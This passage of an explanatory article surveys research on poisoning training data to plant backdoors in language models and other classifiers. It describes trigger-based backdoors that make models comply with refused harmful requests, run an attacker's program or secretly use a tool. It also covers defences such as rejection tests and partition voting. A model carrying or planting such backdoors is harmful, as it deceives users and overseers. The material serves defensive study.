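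They chose a backdoor that does little harm: it makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Gibberish has a high perplexity, so the team compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

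The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on both models even though these shares differed by a factor of more than 20. However, 250 was probably not far above the minimum, since Anthropic's charts show that the smallest model learned the backdoor later and more weakly than the others.

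Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, which they added during fine-tuning, made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

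Suppose a backdoor needs 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If the developer doubled the clean text, the attacker would have to write about 310,000. But if the backdoor needs a fixed 250 documents, doubling the clean text does not make the attacker write more. It may help the attacker, because a larger collection draws on more websites where someone could post a document.

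A plausible reason for the fixed count is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't counteract what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned documents.

Clean data does dilute a more general kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without planting a backdoor, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

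Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. In a simple mathematical model where everything varies smoothly, a is 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. A developer worried about general quality should therefore watch the share of bad data, while one worried about backdoors also has to watch the count.

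Clean data may help more if the model trains on it after the poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, and they found no rule for predicting it.

### More complex behaviour needs more poison

Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

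Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through all these stages, one designed to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models of three sizes on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The table gives the results for a trigger that an attacker must place in text the agent reads. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if it worked in at least one of 32 attempts.

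| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the text) | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The bottom row averages three runs, each using 100 billion tokens of text. Each of the other rows comes from a single run, and the smaller models were trained on less text.

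A second kind of trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, also failed at all three model sizes with 250 poisoned documents. But when poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training data, that trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model. Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

The 250 documents that failed averaged only about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study, so the two results contrast less than they seem to. A fairer comparison is with 2,500 of the shorter documents, which contain about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents did. Even those 2,500 succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts, so this behaviour seems to need far more poison than producing gibberish does.

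The table is not enough to determine whether the count or the share matters for such behaviour. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with 50,000 documents than with 500,000, and three runs of the largest model with the same amount of poison ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Fine-tuning provides clearer evidence. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that made an agent secretly use a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, but it became common from about 1,000. Adding clean examples did not prevent it. This supports the idea that a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, though the number here was several times higher than 250.

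Clean examples also made the backdoor harder to notice. Of 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

All these counts refer to documents that reach the final training set. The 2026 paper *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that an attacker might have to post comments on 100,000 to 1 million web pages for 250 of those pages to survive collection and filtering, and considers this feasible with automated posting. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that getting material into a training set was always the attacker's main difficulty, and that the low count therefore helps attackers less than it seems.

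### False medical claims without a trigger

In a 2025 Nature Medicine article, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre that publicised the work. The poison needed no trigger, so an ordinary question from a patient could bring out a false answer.

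In Souly and colleagues' largest training set, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 of their documents. But a share measured in one dataset does not show whether the same number of documents would do as much damage in a larger one. Clean text often contradicts a false claim about a vaccine but contains nothing about a secret trigger. More accurate medical text might therefore help against false medical claims, and the share of false text on a subject probably matters more than its share of the whole dataset.

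Having experts screen all the medical text is impractical and prohibitively expensive, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems.

### Rejecting emails that make a spam filter worse

A developer could instead test what each contribution does to the model. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed such a test for SpamBayes, a filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. The test was meant to stop attacks that use spam stuffed with ordinary words to teach the filter to reject legitimate mail. When such spam made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

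That 1% understates the amount of poison. Each attack email contained about 90,000 words, so when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they held over six times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on the share of messages from outsiders would therefore work better if the length of those messages were also limited.

The proposed defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests one email at a time:

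1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the test messages.
4. Repeat this with five random draws and average the results. If the new email does significant harm, leave it out of the training data.

In a small trial, the test caught all of these attack emails and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email caused the filter to recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, out of about 25 in each test set. For ordinary spam, the loss was never more than 4.4. A threshold between the two is easy to choose, although an attacker who knew it could presumably stay below it by writing emails with fewer words.

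Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the scores at which the filter classifies a message as spam. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when only 1% of the training messages were poisoned.

### Poison that does not lower accuracy

The rejection test failed against a more focused attack. Suppose a company wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. It sends the customer spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. Training on this spam barely changes how the filter classifies the customer's existing mail, so the test doesn't reject it, and the damage appears only when the bid arrives. In one experiment, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a future email changed the filter's classification of that email 60% of the time.

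A backdoor would probably pass for the same reason, because its effect appears only on inputs with the trigger. Testing documents one at a time is also weak if a backdoor needs many of them. Souly and colleagues found no effect from 100 documents, so adding one to a small clean sample would reveal almost nothing. With a large language model, the test would also require several training runs for every document.

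Developers of malware detectors face this problem because they often train on files that outsiders submit. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi and Meyer (2020) assumed that the attacker cannot choose the labels. For example, an attacker might submit harmless files that share an unusual pattern. The developer correctly labels them harmless, and the model learns to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is safe. Malware with the same pattern may then go undetected.

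The attacks worked on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps, and against several types of model. Severi and Meyer tried several defences and found it difficult to stop the attacks completely, especially when the poisoned files resembled legitimate ones. The poisoned files are correctly labelled, so checking labels more carefully would not help.

### Fifty models and one vote

Instead of trying to find the poison, a developer can limit how much influence each example has. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by training many models on separate data:

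1. Calculate a number from 1 to k from the contents of each training example, and put the example in the set with that number.
2. Train one model on each set, using a fixed procedure that always produces the same model from the same data.
3. Let all k models classify a new input, and return the label with the most votes.

An example's contents alone determine which set it goes into, so adding an example does not move any others. A poisoned example can affect only one model.

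Suppose that there are 50 models, of which 31 vote "harmless", 12 vote "malware" and seven choose other labels. At worst, a poisoned example turns one vote for "harmless" into a vote for "malware", which reduces the lead of 19 by two. After nine poisoned examples, the result is 22 to 21 and "harmless" still wins. A tenth could make it 21 to 22. For a winner with a votes and a runner-up with b, the number of poisoned examples that cannot change the result is

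r = (a − b) / 2, rounded down

or one fewer if this would produce a tie that the runner-up wins. The other labels start further behind, so they need at least as many poisoned examples.

Like PatchCleanser's proof, this one holds against adaptive attackers. It covers insertions and deletions. Altering an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the new version may go into a different set, so a limit of nine covers only four altered examples.

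The guarantee also applies to backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that the trigger must not fool models trained without poisoned data. If it does, it is an ordinary adversarial example, and limiting the influence of training data does not stop it. As with randomised smoothing, a certified label may still be wrong.

### What the guarantee costs

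Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on MNIST's handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10's small photographs. These limits are about 0.8% of MNIST's 60,000 training images and 0.02% of CIFAR-10's 50,000.

The difference comes largely from how much data a useful model needs. To withstand 500 insertions, the winning label needs a lead of about 1,000 votes, which requires at least 1,000 models even if they all agree. Each model then learns from at most 60 digits on average, or about six examples of each numeral. That may be enough to recognise a clearly written 7, but six photographs of each animal are a poor basis for telling cats from dogs. Using more models raises the largest possible lead but makes each model less accurate, and inaccurate models disagree more often. The developer therefore gives up some accuracy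 on clean inputs to get the guarantee, and beyond some point adding models weakens the guarantee too.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting among separately trained models is already close to the best possible defence, provided that each model learns from as few examples as possible, though this is a conjecture and has not been proven.

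### Why language models are hard to split

Language models need a lot of data. To guarantee that 250 poisoned documents cannot change an answer, the winning answer would need a lead of about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models. A developer who divided 260 billion tokens among 500 models would have 520 million for each. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model that the whole collection could train. The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every request.

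Votes are also harder to count when models generate text, because 500 language models will seldom write the same paragraph, whereas a malware detector chooses between a few labels. The models could vote on one token at a time, but the guarantee would then have to hold for every token. If each token independently had a 99% chance of getting a large enough lead, a 500-token answer would be fully certified less than 1% of the time.

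An approach that needs less compute would be to fine-tune 50 copies of one pretrained model, each on a separate set of examples. This could protect a classifier against poisoned fine-tuning data. But all 50 copies would inherit any backdoor from pretraining and might vote for the attacker's answer, just as sensors with a shared fault can outvote a working one.

Splitting the data into a few sets might still make simple backdoors harder to plant, though it would give no useful guarantee. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over five models, each gets about 50, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few. To win a majority vote, an attacker would have to plant the backdoor in three of the five models. Souly and colleagues did not test such a split, and each model would have only a fifth of the data. But splitting would force the attacker to write more documents, while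 adding clean text to a single model's training data apparently does not.
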